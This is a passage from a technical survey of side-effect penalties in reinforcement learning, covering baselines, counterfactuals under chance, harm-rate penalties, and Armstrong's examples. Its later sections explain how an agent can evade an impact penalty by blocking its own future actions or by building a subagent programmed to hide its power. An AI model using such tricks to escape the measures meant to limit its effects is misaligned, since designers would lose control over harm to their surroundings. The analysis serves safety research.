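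Even so, each restart brings back the stepwise baseline's fault. In one of Filan's test cases, an agent builds a nuclear power plant, which then causes pollution. If the reward arrives when the plant is finished, the agent is penalized once for the predicted pollution, which then becomes part of the baseline, and it has no further reason to clean up. The designer also has to keep the reward sparse, leaving out the small rewards for progress often added to speed up learning. If the driving agent received one for every hundred metres, the baseline could restart while the car was heading for the pedestrian. Krakovna herself called resetting the baseline "a bit hacky" in the interview.

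Naiff and Goel consider restarting at fixed intervals instead. The agent would choose a policy for the next $\tau$ steps, and the penalty would compare the results with those of $\tau$ steps of inaction. Within each interval the agent could undo its effects, which could be helpful or harmful, and the penalty would miss effects that appeared after the interval ended. This doesn't require sparse rewards, but the designer has to know how long effects take to appear and how soon people come to rely on them.

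A different approach is to refund the penalty when the agent undoes an effect. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, report that their penalties prevented side effects in gridworlds while still letting agents complete their tasks. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the agent's state and the baseline state at time $t$, with $D_0 = 0$. In Naiff and Goel's description, the agent pays $\gamma D_{t+1} - D_t$ at each step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

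$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma D_{t+1} - D_t\big) = \gamma^T D_T$$

The main theorem of *All's Well That Ends Well* is that the total penalty depends only on the final state. If an open door counts as a distance of 1, opening it adds a penalty of $\gamma$, and closing it on the next step cancels that penalty after discounting. But the penalty doesn't distinguish good undoing from bad. With the initial inaction baseline, an agent that has already collected a single reward for rescuing a vase can still lower its total penalty by breaking the vase before the episode ends. If the episode never ends and the distance is bounded, $\gamma^T D_T$ shrinks to 0, so the penalty has no effect on which policy is best.

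Lindner and colleagues, who regard the problem as unsolved, propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be free to undo anything except the consequences of reaching the goal. This works for the door, which the agent opens before reaching the goal, and for the cancer patients, whose longer lives result from the cure. The method requires a causal graph and a clearly defined goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave other tasks to future work. Even with both, the power plant is a problem, because running it causes both the electricity and the pollution. To make the agent clean up the pollution but leave the electricity alone, the designer would also have to specify which of the two people want.

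## Chance events: which counterfactual world the agent is compared with

Most of the examples so far have had a single baseline world. For example, the vase always falls off the belt after step 3 if left alone. When chance is involved, the same baseline policy can lead to many worlds, and the designer must choose which to compare with the agent's. One option is to average over all of them. Another is to use the world that would have occurred this time, with the same visitors and the same luck.

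### A vase that breaks one time in ten

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the choice in an appendix to their 2020 paper. The baseline policy is to do nothing. A person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person in those 10% of cases, and should not itself break the vase in the other 90%.

Suppose the penalty is 1 if the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. The simplest simulation gives each world its own random draws, as the published future-task algorithm does. If the agent does nothing, the person breaks the vase in exactly one world with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the agent stops the person at the door, its own vase is always whole, so the worlds differ only when the baseline vase breaks, which has probability 0.10. Interfering therefore has a lower expected penalty than doing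 nothing. Averaging over many baseline draws leaves these expected penalties unchanged, so the average penalty that a finite reward machine can approximate is also lower for interfering.

The table also shows two other ways of comparing the worlds. With shared noise, the person takes the same steps in both. The last column gives the difference between the two worlds' probabilities of a broken vase.

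| Course of action | Independent draws | Shared noise | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop the person | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smash the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stop the person, then smash the vase one time in ten | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Only shared noise gives doing nothing a lower penalty than every other plan. The difference in probabilities also gives doing nothing zero penalty, but it gives the last plan zero penalty too, even though that plan replaces the person's accidents with the agent's own.

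The problem with independent draws isn't specific to 10%. If the person breaks the vase with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $2p(1-p)$ for doing nothing, $p$ for stopping the person and $1-p$ for smashing the vase. The agent therefore minimizes its expected penalty by guaranteeing the more likely outcome, which means stopping the person when $p$ is below one half and smashing the vase when $p$ is above it. Penalizing only losses doesn't help either, since at $p = 0.1$ the expected penalty is still 0.09 for doing nothing and zero for stopping the person.

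Attainable utility preservation avoids this problem because its action values average over chance events. If an auxiliary reward is 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken, doing nothing has a value of 0.9 and stopping the person has a value of 1. The penalty is therefore 0 for doing nothing and 0.10 for stopping the person, as with shared noise. But this works only while the accident is still in the future for both actions. With a start-of-episode baseline, the agent's vase is already whole or broken when the two are compared. Comparing its value of 1 or 0 with the baseline average of 0.9 gives an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.18 again.

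### Running both worlds on the same noise

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent should be compared with a specific counterfactual. They suggest fixing the random seed, the number that determines all of a simulation's random draws, and refining the definition of interference to match. Under the refined definition, an interference incentive exists if, for a given seed, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy.

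To see what this does to the learning problem, write each step of the world as a fixed function $f$ of the state, the action and a random input $u_t$, drawn afresh at every step. Both worlds use the same input:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t), \qquad s'_{t+1} = f(s'_t, \pi'(s'_t), u_t)$$

For a baseline policy $\pi'$ that does not act at random, the paired state then has the transition probabilities

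$$\tilde P\big((x,x') \mid (s,s'),a\big) = \sum_{u} P(u)\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(s,a,u)=x\big]\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(s',\pi'(s'),u)=x'\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum depends only on the current pair and the action, so the pairs still form an MDP and Q-learning works as before. Each world on its own also keeps its old transition probabilities, and only the correlation between the two has changed. If a random influence lasts for several steps, like a spell of wet weather, the designer has to include it in the state.

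The earlier proof that the future-task method does not reward interference also holds in a world with chance events if the noise is shared. The world is deterministic for any one sequence of random inputs, so the proof applies to each sequence, and averaging over the sequences preserves its inequality. The real agent and the reference agent must also share noise during the imagined future tasks. Otherwise they could start from the same state and reach the goal at different times.

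Giving both simulations the same seed may not be enough to make their chance events match. Many simulators take random numbers in order from a single stream. If the agent takes an action that uses one extra number, every later event in its world gets a different draw than the matching event in the baseline world, so the two worlds can differ even in events the action didn't affect. To prevent this, each event needs its own draw, labelled by what the event is and when it happens. The programmer therefore has to decide which events in the two worlds count as the same event.

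### When the other world is hidden

Krakovna and colleagues write that it is unclear how to condition on a random seed outside simulation. If an agent in the real world stops a person at the door, nobody finds out whether the vase would have broken. The penalty depends on a baseline state that the agent cannot see, which makes the problem partially observable.

The usual remedy for partial observability, which da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe, is to keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. Here the belief concerns only the baseline half of the pair. Let $q_t(s')$ be the probability, given everything that has happened so far, that the baseline world is in $s'$. After the agent takes action $a_t$ and observes $s_{t+1}$, the belief becomes

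$$q_{t+1}(x') = \frac{\sum_{s'} q_t(s')\, \tilde P\big((s_{t+1},x') \mid (s_t,s'),a_t\big)}{\sum_{y'} \sum_{s'} q_t(s')\, \tilde P\big((s_{t+1},y') \mid (s_t,s'),a_t\big)}$$

The expected penalty for the step is the average deviation from the possible baseline states, weighted by $q_{t+1}$. The agent's state and the belief together are again enough to predict what comes next, so they can serve as the state of an MDP. This MDP has far more states, because a belief can take infinitely many values.

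In the vase example, an agent that does nothing knows that its own world is the baseline world, so its penalty is 0. An agent that stops the person believes that the baseline vase is broken with probability 0.1, so its expected penalty is 0.10. These penalties are the same as under shared noise, and computing them requires no simulator. But the update requires the joint probabilities $\tilde P$, which nobody can measure in most other cases.

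### Why transition probabilities do not settle the answer

Suppose the agent moves the vase from a shelf to a table, and the person comes in and breaks it. Would the vase have broken if the agent had left it on the shelf?

Counterfactual inference answers such questions in three steps. The first is to infer the noise, that is, which random inputs could have led to what happened and how probable each of them now is. The second is to change the action, here by leaving the vase on the shelf. The third is to predict what the same inputs would then have caused. All three steps need a structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines this as a set of unobserved background variables, a probability distribution over them, a set of observed variables, and a function for each observed variable that determines its value from the others.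 The function $f$ and the distribution of $u_t$ above form such a model.

The transition probabilities of an MDP contain less information than a penalty with shared noise requires. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal knowledge: seeing, doing and imagining. Experiments can show whether braking hard will avoid an accident, which is a question about doing, without showing whether it was the braking that prevented the accident, which is a question about imagining. Transition probabilities belong to the level of doing, while a penalty with shared noise belongs to the level of imagining.

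To see the gap, suppose the person breaks the vase 10% of the time wherever it stands. At least three causal models fit.

| Causal model | Chance that a vase broken on the table would also have broken on the shelf | Average penalty for moving the vase |
|---|---|---|
| A clumsy person breaks the vase wherever it is | 1 | 0 |
| Accidents at the shelf and at the table are independent | 0.1 | 0.18 |
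| The person bumps into the shelf or the table, never both | 0 | 0.20 |

The vase is in only one place in each episode, so all three models predict the same data, however many episodes the designer records. Extra observations, such as a film of the person's route through the room, might help distinguish the models. Otherwise the designer has to assume one of them. A simulator also has such an assumption built in, because its programmer chose one of the models, perhaps without noticing, when deciding whether the shelf and the table should use the same random number.

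### Assuming a correlation: the harm rate

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Jingyi Li, Peng Wu and Chengchun Shi, bases a penalty for medical decisions on an assumption of this kind. In its opening example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter.

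Let $Y(a)$ be the immediate outcome a patient would have under action $a$, with larger values better. The harm rate of $a$ relative to a reference action $a'$, for patients in state $x$, is

$$\text{HR}(x;a,a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid X = x\big)$$

The definition involves two outcomes for the same patient, only one of which anyone can observe. Li and colleagues therefore join the two with a Gaussian copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen correlation $\rho$. If both outcomes are normally distributed, with means $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,a')$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$, then

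$$\text{HR}(x;a,a') = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a treatment has a mean outcome of 1.0, the reference has 0.5, and both variances are 1. At $\rho = 0$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$ and the harm rate is $\Phi(-0.354)$, or about 36%. At $\rho = 0.9$, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.2}$ and the harm rate is $\Phi(-1.118)$, or about 13%. The harm rate falls to 0 as $\rho$ approaches 1 and rises to 40% at $\rho = -1$. The data are the same in every case, so they cannot identify $\rho$, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend trying a range of plausible values.

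An action cannot harm anyone relative to itself, so the penalty should be 0 when $a = a'$. But for any $\rho$ below 1 the formula gives $\Phi(0)$, or one half, because it treats two copies of the same outcome as different draws. A program has to set this penalty to 0 separately, or it will penalize the reference action much as a penalty computed from independent draws penalizes doing nothing.

The method has two stages. First, the designer uses recorded data to estimate the mean and variance of the outcome for each state and action, computes the harm rates, and subtracts $\beta$ times the harm rate from every recorded outcome. Second, the designer runs fitted Q-iteration on the adjusted records to learn a policy. Fitted Q-iteration is a batch variant of Q-learning that repeatedly fits a regression to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. It needs no modification here because the adjusted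 reward depends only on the current state and action.

To estimate the harm rates, Li and colleagues assume that the states are Markov, that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of treatment and its result, and that the copula and $\rho$ are correct. Their guarantees also require technical conditions, including that action values are linear in known features and that the data cover those features well. The learned policy's shortfall then has three sources, which are errors in the harm rates, limited data in the second stage, and stopping after finitely many iterations. Another theorem bounds the policy's excess harm if the best action is rarely almost tied with another.

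More data shrinks the second part, but not the error from a wrong $\rho$. In the example above, assuming 0.9 when the truth is 0 understates the harm rate by 23 percentage points, however much data is collected. The bound multiplies the largest such error by a factor that grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at the discount factor used in the experiments.

### What the harm-rate experiments measured

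Li and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with one treatment and one control. These are averages over 100 repetitions of their linear simulation, where "harm" means the average size of the loss, not how often it occurs.

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring harm | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| Penalizing harm, $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| Penalizing harm, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.712 | 0.043 |
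| Penalizing harm, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Acting at random | 1.548 | 0.134 |

A small penalty removes almost half of the harm while reducing the outcome by less than 2%. The main text gives $\beta = 0.5$ for this result, but the supplementary figures place it at 0.1. As $\beta$ rises above 0.5, the agent gives up more of the outcome without causing less harm, and at 0.9 it does worse than an agent that acts at random.

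The simulation's equations suggest why. The treatment changes the immediate outcome by −0.6 times the patient's state and raises the next state, so when the state is positive, it does damage now and some good later. An agent that ignores harm accepts this trade-off, but the harm rate includes only the immediate loss. The simulation also uses the same noise for both actions, which matches the method's assumption that $\rho = 1$, so it does not test the effect of assuming the wrong correlation.

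The harm rate thus compares single actions, as the stepwise inaction baseline does. Li and colleagues also define a version with a reference policy, but it uses only the action that policy would take in the patient's current state. It misses delayed damage because it leaves out the months of treatment that the reference policy would have given.

The second test used 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. There were four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. The policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With $\beta = 5$, the outcomes and harm rates were 5.112 and 8.1% at $\rho = 0$, 5.085 and 10.9% at $\rho = 0.5$, and 5.246 and 11.3% at $\rho = 1$. The treatments in the records had a worse outcome (3.345) and a higher harm rate (38.3%) than any of these policies.

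The results vary little with $\rho$, which is encouraging, but the harm rates are the method's own estimates, since nobody can observe the outcome of a treatment that a patient did not have. The policy that ignores harm also has a published harm rate of 26.8% at all three correlations, which is hard to reconcile with a formula in which the harm rate depends on $\rho$.

### Bounds that hold for every causal model

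One can find the range of answers across all the causal models that fit, instead of assuming a correlation. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derived exact formulas for this range. Searching for it directly is impractical because each value of the noise specifies where every action would lead from every state, and a world with only ten states and two actions has $10^{20}$ such specifications. Lally and colleagues showed that the range depends on just two probability distributions, one for the action the agent took and one for the alternative.

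Suppose the two actions can never lead to the same state. Let $p$ be the probability of what actually happened, and $q$ the probability of some outcome under the alternative. Given what happened, the chance that the alternative would have had that outcome lies between

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{p+q-1}{p}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\; \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

The vase breaks 10% of the time if the agent does nothing. The third and fourth rows add a case in which the agent moves the vase to a busy doorway, where it breaks 30% of the time.

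| What the agent did and what happened | $p$ | Chance that the baseline vase broke |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the person; the vase is whole | 1 | exactly 0.1 |
| Moved it to the table; it is whole | 0.9 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Moved it to the doorway; it is whole | 0.7 | 0 to 0.14 |
| Moved it to the doorway; it broke | 0.3 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Moved it to the table; it broke | 0.1 | 0 to 1 |

If the agent did nothing, no range is necessary, because the same action with the same noise has the same result. The bounds are therefore tight enough to solve Krakovna and colleagues' original problem. In every causal model, the penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 0.10 for stopping the person. The bounds also show that at least two thirds of the breakages in the doorway would not have happened without the move, but they give no information about the breakage on the table.

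Two further assumptions narrow the range. Counterfactual stability holds that a different action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one observed. Counterfactual monotonicity holds that observing an outcome never lowers its probability in the counterfactual world, and never raises the probability of outcomes that could have happened instead. Lally and colleagues acknowledge that without these assumptions the bounds are often loose or run from 0 to 1.

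These assumptions have no effect when the two actions lead to different states. If the state records only whether the vase is broken, stability implies that a vase that broke on the table would certainly have broken on the shelf. If the state also records where the vase is, the probability that it would have broken on the shelf can again be anything from 0 to 1. The second case is the usual one for side-effect penalties, because an agent's actions nearly always change something in the state, if only the agent's own position. The designer could model the vase separately from its position, but that is again a decision about the causal model.

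The chance that the two worlds differ can also grow over time. Suppose that, after the agent has moved the vase, someone has a 1% chance of breaking it each day, whichever place it is in. If the same accidents would happen in both places, the two worlds never differ in whether the vase is broken. If an accident on any given day can happen in only one place, they differ after 30 days with probability 0.39.

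In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti extend the bounds to worlds where the designer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. They tested the bounds in a gridworld, using recorded runs of one policy to bound the value of another, whose true value was 333, and averaging over 100 runs.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
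|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 1,000,000 simulated paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

The bounds contain the true value each time, but even under both assumptions a width of 138 remains, however much data the designer collects. Part of that width may come from the method, which bounds each transition separately and so allows combinations of probabilities that no single causal model could produce.

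A designer could still use the upper bound as the penalty. It would never penalize an agent that had done nothing so far, and would otherwise use the worst case. Planning for the worst case seems workable. On a small navigation task called Frozen Lake, policies that Lally and colleagues optimized this way had an average worst-case value of 34.6, against −4.8 for policies that relied on the Gumbel-max model, a popular causal model. In their largest comparison, computing the bounds took 10 seconds and the Gumbel-max version took 293. But they were looking for the fewest changes of action that would have rescued a failed run. As a side-effect penalty, the upper bound would penalize the agent for every vase that broke after the agent moved it to the table, even if the person would have broken it anyway.

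### Learning to predict the other world

When the designer has no model of the world, the agent may be able to learn one. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains counterfactual world models, which also take what actually happened as input and predict what a different action would have led to under the same randomness. This can be easier than ordinary prediction, because the model can copy everything the action does not affect from what actually happened.

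They build such models in two ways. If a simulator is available, they train the model on pairs of transitions with shared noise. Otherwise, they train an ordinary diffusion world model, which turns random noise into a picture of the next moment, and run it backwards to recover the noise that would have produced the real picture. The model then generates a new picture from the same noise but with a different action.

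Kim and colleagues tried the second way on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which a running dinosaur has to avoid random cacti and birds. In regions with obstacles, the counterfactual model's error per picture was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for the ordinary model. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.77% of obstacles, compared with 7.89% for those trained with the ordinary model. With a perfect simulator instead of a learned model, the figures were 3.29% with shared noise and 7.31% without. However, the standard deviation over 15 training runs was about 14 percentage points for the agents without shared noise, so a few failed runs may account for much of the gap, and the advantage seems to be mainly in reliability.

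Kim and colleagues use the counterfactual to keep a lucky run from looking like a good decision, rather than to define a penalty. They subtract the average return of the alternatives from the return the agent actually got. They prove that the agent's updates are correct on average under any causal model that matches the transition probabilities, and that the choice of model affects only how noisy the updates are. The updates are correct on average because the average of a difference depends only on the two separate averages, not on how the two worlds are correlated.

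A penalty for the two vases being in different conditions depends on how often both break together, so it is not a difference of averages, and the causal model becomes part of the agent's objective. The theory behind the diffusion method guarantees counterfactuals that are exact for some causal model consistent with the data, but it does not identify which one. Two diffusion models that fit the same recordings equally well could therefore assign different penalties for moving the vase to the table.

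## Whether an agent can lower its penalty by changing the comparison

The designer chooses the baseline, the deviation measure and, where chance plays a part, the causal model, but the agent may also be able to change the comparison. An attainable utility penalty, for example, compares what the agent can do now with what it could have done otherwise, and the agent's actions affect both. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that this makes such penalties time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent has an incentive to restrict its own future choices. Others could exploit such an agent, because it would give up reward to have those choices restricted.

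### The robot and the two buttons

Armstrong's example is a gridworld with a blue button and a red one. On each turn a robot can move north, east, south or west, or do nothing. It earns a reward $r$ the first time it stands on the blue button. The penalty is attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward, $p$, for standing on the red button for the first time. From $n$ steps away, the best way to collect $p$ is to walk straight there, so the auxiliary value is $p\gamma^n$. With the stepwise baseline, a move that takes the robot from $n$ steps away to $m$ steps away therefore has a penalty of

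$$p\,\big|\gamma^n - \gamma^m\big|$$

The robot starts 8 steps from the blue button and 7 from the red one. The direct route passes within 3 steps of the red button and ends 7 steps from it, which fits a straight corridor with the red button three squares south of its middle. The other route takes 46 steps and leads up to 30 steps away from the red button. While the robot gets steadily closer to the red button, most terms of the successive penalties cancel, so the penalties for the first half of the direct route add up to $p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)$, and the second half adds the same amount.

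Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, without using up a turn. The quickest way to the red button is to walk to the middle of the corridor, wait for the block to end, and take three steps south. This takes $n+3$ turns, so the auxiliary value drops from $p\gamma^7$ to $p\gamma^{n+3}$, and the robot is penalized once for the difference. Walking to the blue button then adds no penalty. Wherever the robot is in the corridor, it would have to wait for the block to end before going south, so moving and standing still leave it the same number of turns from the red button. This works if the block lasts at least 12 turns, enough for the 8-step walk and 4 steps back to the middle.

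The table shows the totals for $r = 2$ and $p = 1$.

| Course of action | Reward | Penalty | Total, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Total, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | $r\gamma^8$ | $2p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)$ | 0.36 | 1.769 |
| Long route | $r\gamma^{46}$ | $2p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{30})$ | −0.86 | 0.875 |
| Block south for 31 turns, then direct route | $r\gamma^8$ | $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{34})$ | 0.41 | 1.624 |
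| Block south for 12 turns, then direct route | $r\gamma^8$ | $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{15})$ | 0.59 | 1.773 |

Armstrong states that a block of more than 30 turns gives a lower penalty than either route. This is true at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.99, where such a long block changes the auxiliary value more than the walk would have. (For a 31-turn block, the claim fails above about 0.91.) His argument still holds with the shorter block. The penalty for blocking south for 12 turns is $\gamma^4(1+\gamma^4)/2$ times the penalty for the direct route, so it is smaller at every discount factor below 1. Armstrong adds up the penalties without discounting them, but discounting them would not change this.

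The example is odd because the robot never planned to go south. People usually restrict their future choices to stop themselves from doing something they might otherwise do, but this robot would have walked past the red button anyway. The block only changes how soon the robot could press the button if it tried, and the penalty depends on that time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot would give up as much as 0.23 in reward to use the 12-turn block.

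The other baselines create a similar incentive. Nothing here moves by itself, so the starting state and initial inaction baselines both compare the robot with one that stays 7 steps from the red button. The penalty at distance $n$ is then $p|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$ on every step. The robot would gain from any restriction that sacrificed little reward and kept it from reaching the red button in fewer than seven turns.

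### Where the incentive comes from

In his next post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concludes that the inconsistency arises because the deviation measure involves optimizing over the actions available to the agent, not because the stepwise baseline resets on every turn.

His reasoning is easiest to follow if we write the penalty as $f(\mu, A, s_t, b_t)$, where $\mu$ is the environment and $A$ is the set of actions. Suppose $f$ does not depend on $A$, like the simple measure that checks whether a vase is whole in both worlds. The stepwise penalty is then an ordinary reward that stays the same when an action is removed from $A$, so the agent has no reason to restrict itself, and resetting the baseline is harmless in this respect. But attainable utility and reachability are both maxima over the policies the agent could follow. Removing "south" from $A$ can change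 those maxima even if the agent's surroundings stay the same.

Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, replied that penalties like attainable utility preservation give the agent a Markovian reward, which normally makes an agent time-consistent. In his view, the example is an exception only because it treats the block as outside the environment even though the block affects the penalty. If the block is part of the environment, the state has to include it.

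For the robot, this means adding the number of blocked turns that remain. Without that number, a learner would find that the first step along the corridor has a penalty of 0.053 on some occasions and 0 on others (at $\gamma = 0.9$), which is a reward conflict. Adding it makes the penalty Markovian again, but Shah didn't offer this as a solution because the reward would then depend on whether the robot had restricted itself, which is intuitively not what a designer wants.

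Armstrong makes the same point by adding states in which going south has the same effect as doing nothing, instead of removing "south" from the set of actions. The agent moves itself into one of these states. Its action set never changes, so it counts as time-consistent. The two descriptions match step for step, and in both the best plan is to block the move south.

Shah's reply shows that a standard algorithm can optimize the penalty and that the resulting agent will stick to its plans, but this does not improve the plans. Armstrong shows that the optimal plan can include a manoeuvre that serves neither the task nor the surroundings, though "time-inconsistent" may be the wrong name for this fault. A penalty can therefore be easy to optimize and still reward the wrong thing. If anything, the fault will occur more reliably with an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge, because the agent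 will eventually find the manoeuvre.

A reader commenting on Armstrong's post suggests that much depends on who calculates the penalty. Something outside the agent could calculate it as though the robot could still go south. The trick works only if news of the restriction reaches that calculator, and an agent that can send this news might also promise never to take an action with more than the minimum penalty. If the calculator accepted the promise, it would leave the high-penalty actions out of the comparison.

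Ignoring the block would solve the button example, but that fix is hard to extend to physical restrictions. The same reader asks about an agent that breaks its own legs. All of its original actions are still available, but they no longer do anything. A calculator that ignored every such change would also ignore side effects such as a door the agent has jammed shut. If the agent learns its auxiliary values from experience, as model-free AUP does, it learns them with its restrictions in place.

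This problem is an example of what *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if controlling that variable is a means of getting more utility. For instance, a content recommender rewarded for clicks may have such an incentive on its users' opinions. The paper's remedy is to reward predicted clicks instead, using a prediction that the system cannot affect by changing opinions. The initial inaction baseline similarly uses a baseline state that the agent cannot influence, but the agent can still change the other half of the comparison, its own abilities.

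### Building a helper

An agent can also restrict itself by handing the work to a subagent, which is another agent that it builds, such as a second robot. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong treats this as the clearest case of a general problem: if a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can evade it by limiting what it could do.

The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable because it never penalizes doing nothing, a property that Turner and colleagues count as an advantage. Suppose an agent builds a helper, switches it on and does nothing from then on. Building the helper can incur a penalty, but on every step where the agent does nothing, the helper is at work in both the actual state and the baseline state. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that, in a deterministic world, the one-step penalty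 is then 0 under every deviation measure, whatever the helper does.

Under an attainable utility penalty, an agent can build a helper without being penalized. In Armstrong's second gridworld, the agent can assemble a helper from three parts lying beside it. The auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot stands on a red button. Before attaching the legs, the agent programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then act freely. While the agent builds, programs and activates the helper, its quickest way to earn the auxiliary reward is still to walk straight to the button, so its auxiliary value never differs from the baseline. In more complicated worlds, the helper would have to assist or obstruct the agent just enough to keep each auxiliary value steady for as long as the agent seemed to be pursuing that reward.

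Turner proposed closing this loophole by using the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward. A helper that reduced the agent's ability to do the task would then defeat its own purpose. Armstrong responded with a subtler program for the helper. Suppose the helper takes $N$ turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the helper holds the agent back for one turn and then pursues the task. If the agent finishes one turn late, the helper starts immediately. Work on the task begins at the same time whether the agent continues building or pauses for a turn, so the expected task reward is the same and the penalty is 0. Turner lists this among the remaining problems but expects a better design to fix it.

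### One policy for the baseline and the rollouts

The inaction rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues help because they look more than one step ahead. When the agent activates the helper, the penalty compares a future in which the helper is active with one in which it is not. In both futures the agent does nothing, as it actually intends to. The helper therefore cannot tell the imagined future from the real one, so it cannot behave well only in the imagined one.

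This protection disappears if the designer uses different policies for the baseline and the rollouts. On a winding road, the designer might let the rollouts follow the road while the baseline still replaces the last action with a no-op. The agent could then program its helper to preserve the agent's auxiliary values as long as the agent follows the road, and to act without restriction otherwise. The rollouts would show no change in those values. But the agent would actually do nothing, which keeps its later penalties at 0 and means the helper no longer has to preserve the values.

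In the comments, a reader doubted that this would work, because the agent would have to follow the rollout policy to restrain the helper. Armstrong replied that the trick requires two different policies, which is the reason to use one policy for both purposes. He added that the stepwise baseline then becomes an inaction baseline. The reader objected that the stepwise comparison always branches off at the latest step, so the two baselines are equal only on the first step. Armstrong answered that they coincide here because the agent does nothing after building the helper.

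Both are right, but they apply to different agents. The two baselines still differ for an agent that keeps acting. But if an agent has built a helper and stopped, the single penalty at activation covers everything the helper will do, compared with a world in which the agent never switched it on. This amounts to an initial inaction comparison that starts at activation, with the whole penalty applied before the helper acts. Designers who replace the no-op with a better default policy should therefore replace it in both places.

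Krakovna argued in her exchange with Armstrong that rollouts make the problem fairly small. In her view, the agent can escape the penalty only with helpers that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, and the designer can add an auxiliary reward that any helper would achieve, such as one for reaching any state except the one before the helper existed. Armstrong thought this required a definition of a subagent. Krakovna replied that it requires only recognizing the starting state.

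His other objection is harder to answer. The penalty for building a helper must be larger than the penalty for the agent's other useful plans, not just larger than 0, because designers lower the penalty weight until the agent does something useful. Krakovna acknowledged that building a helper could incur a smaller penalty. With rollouts, an agent that steers a car may be penalized at every bend, while an agent that builds a driver is penalized once.

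### Measures that refer to the agent's own abilities

With the initial inaction baseline, doing nothing late in the episode does not make the actual world match the baseline world, because the baseline world never contained a helper. Whether the agent can still use a helper to lower its penalty depends on the deviation measure. Armstrong calls a measure indexical if it refers to the abilities of one particular agent.

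The proposal known as twenty billion questions is an example of a measure that is not indexical. It compares a vast number of facts about the two worlds, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange (Naiff and Goel's examples). The penalty is the same whether the agent or a helper changes these facts, so building a helper does not lower it.

Indexical measures differ according to whether they penalize losses or gains. Let $V$ be the most auxiliary reward that the agent could bring about, given how the helper would respond. Let $V^+$ be the most that the two could bring about if both tried, and let $v$ be the value in the baseline world. The agent acting on its own plan can't do better than the pair at its best, so $V \le V^+$, and therefore

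$$\max(v - V,\,0) \ge \max(v - V^+,\,0), \qquad \max(V - v,\,0) \le \max(V^+ - v,\,0)$$

The first inequality implies that an agent penalized for its own losses receives at least as large a penalty as the pair's losses would warrant. The second allows the pair to gain much more power than the agent's penalty for gains reflects.

Armstrong illustrates the second case with an agent that starts 8 turns from a red button. Taking the short corridor to the blue button would bring the agent close to the red one and raise its auxiliary value above the baseline of $\gamma^8$. If the penalty for gains is large enough, the agent takes a 28-turn detour. A helper could walk down the short corridor in 9 turns, so building one is worthwhile if building it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty. When the helper is one step from the red button, it could press the button on the next turn, but the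 agent's own auxiliary value is still $\gamma^8$ because the agent is still at its starting point.

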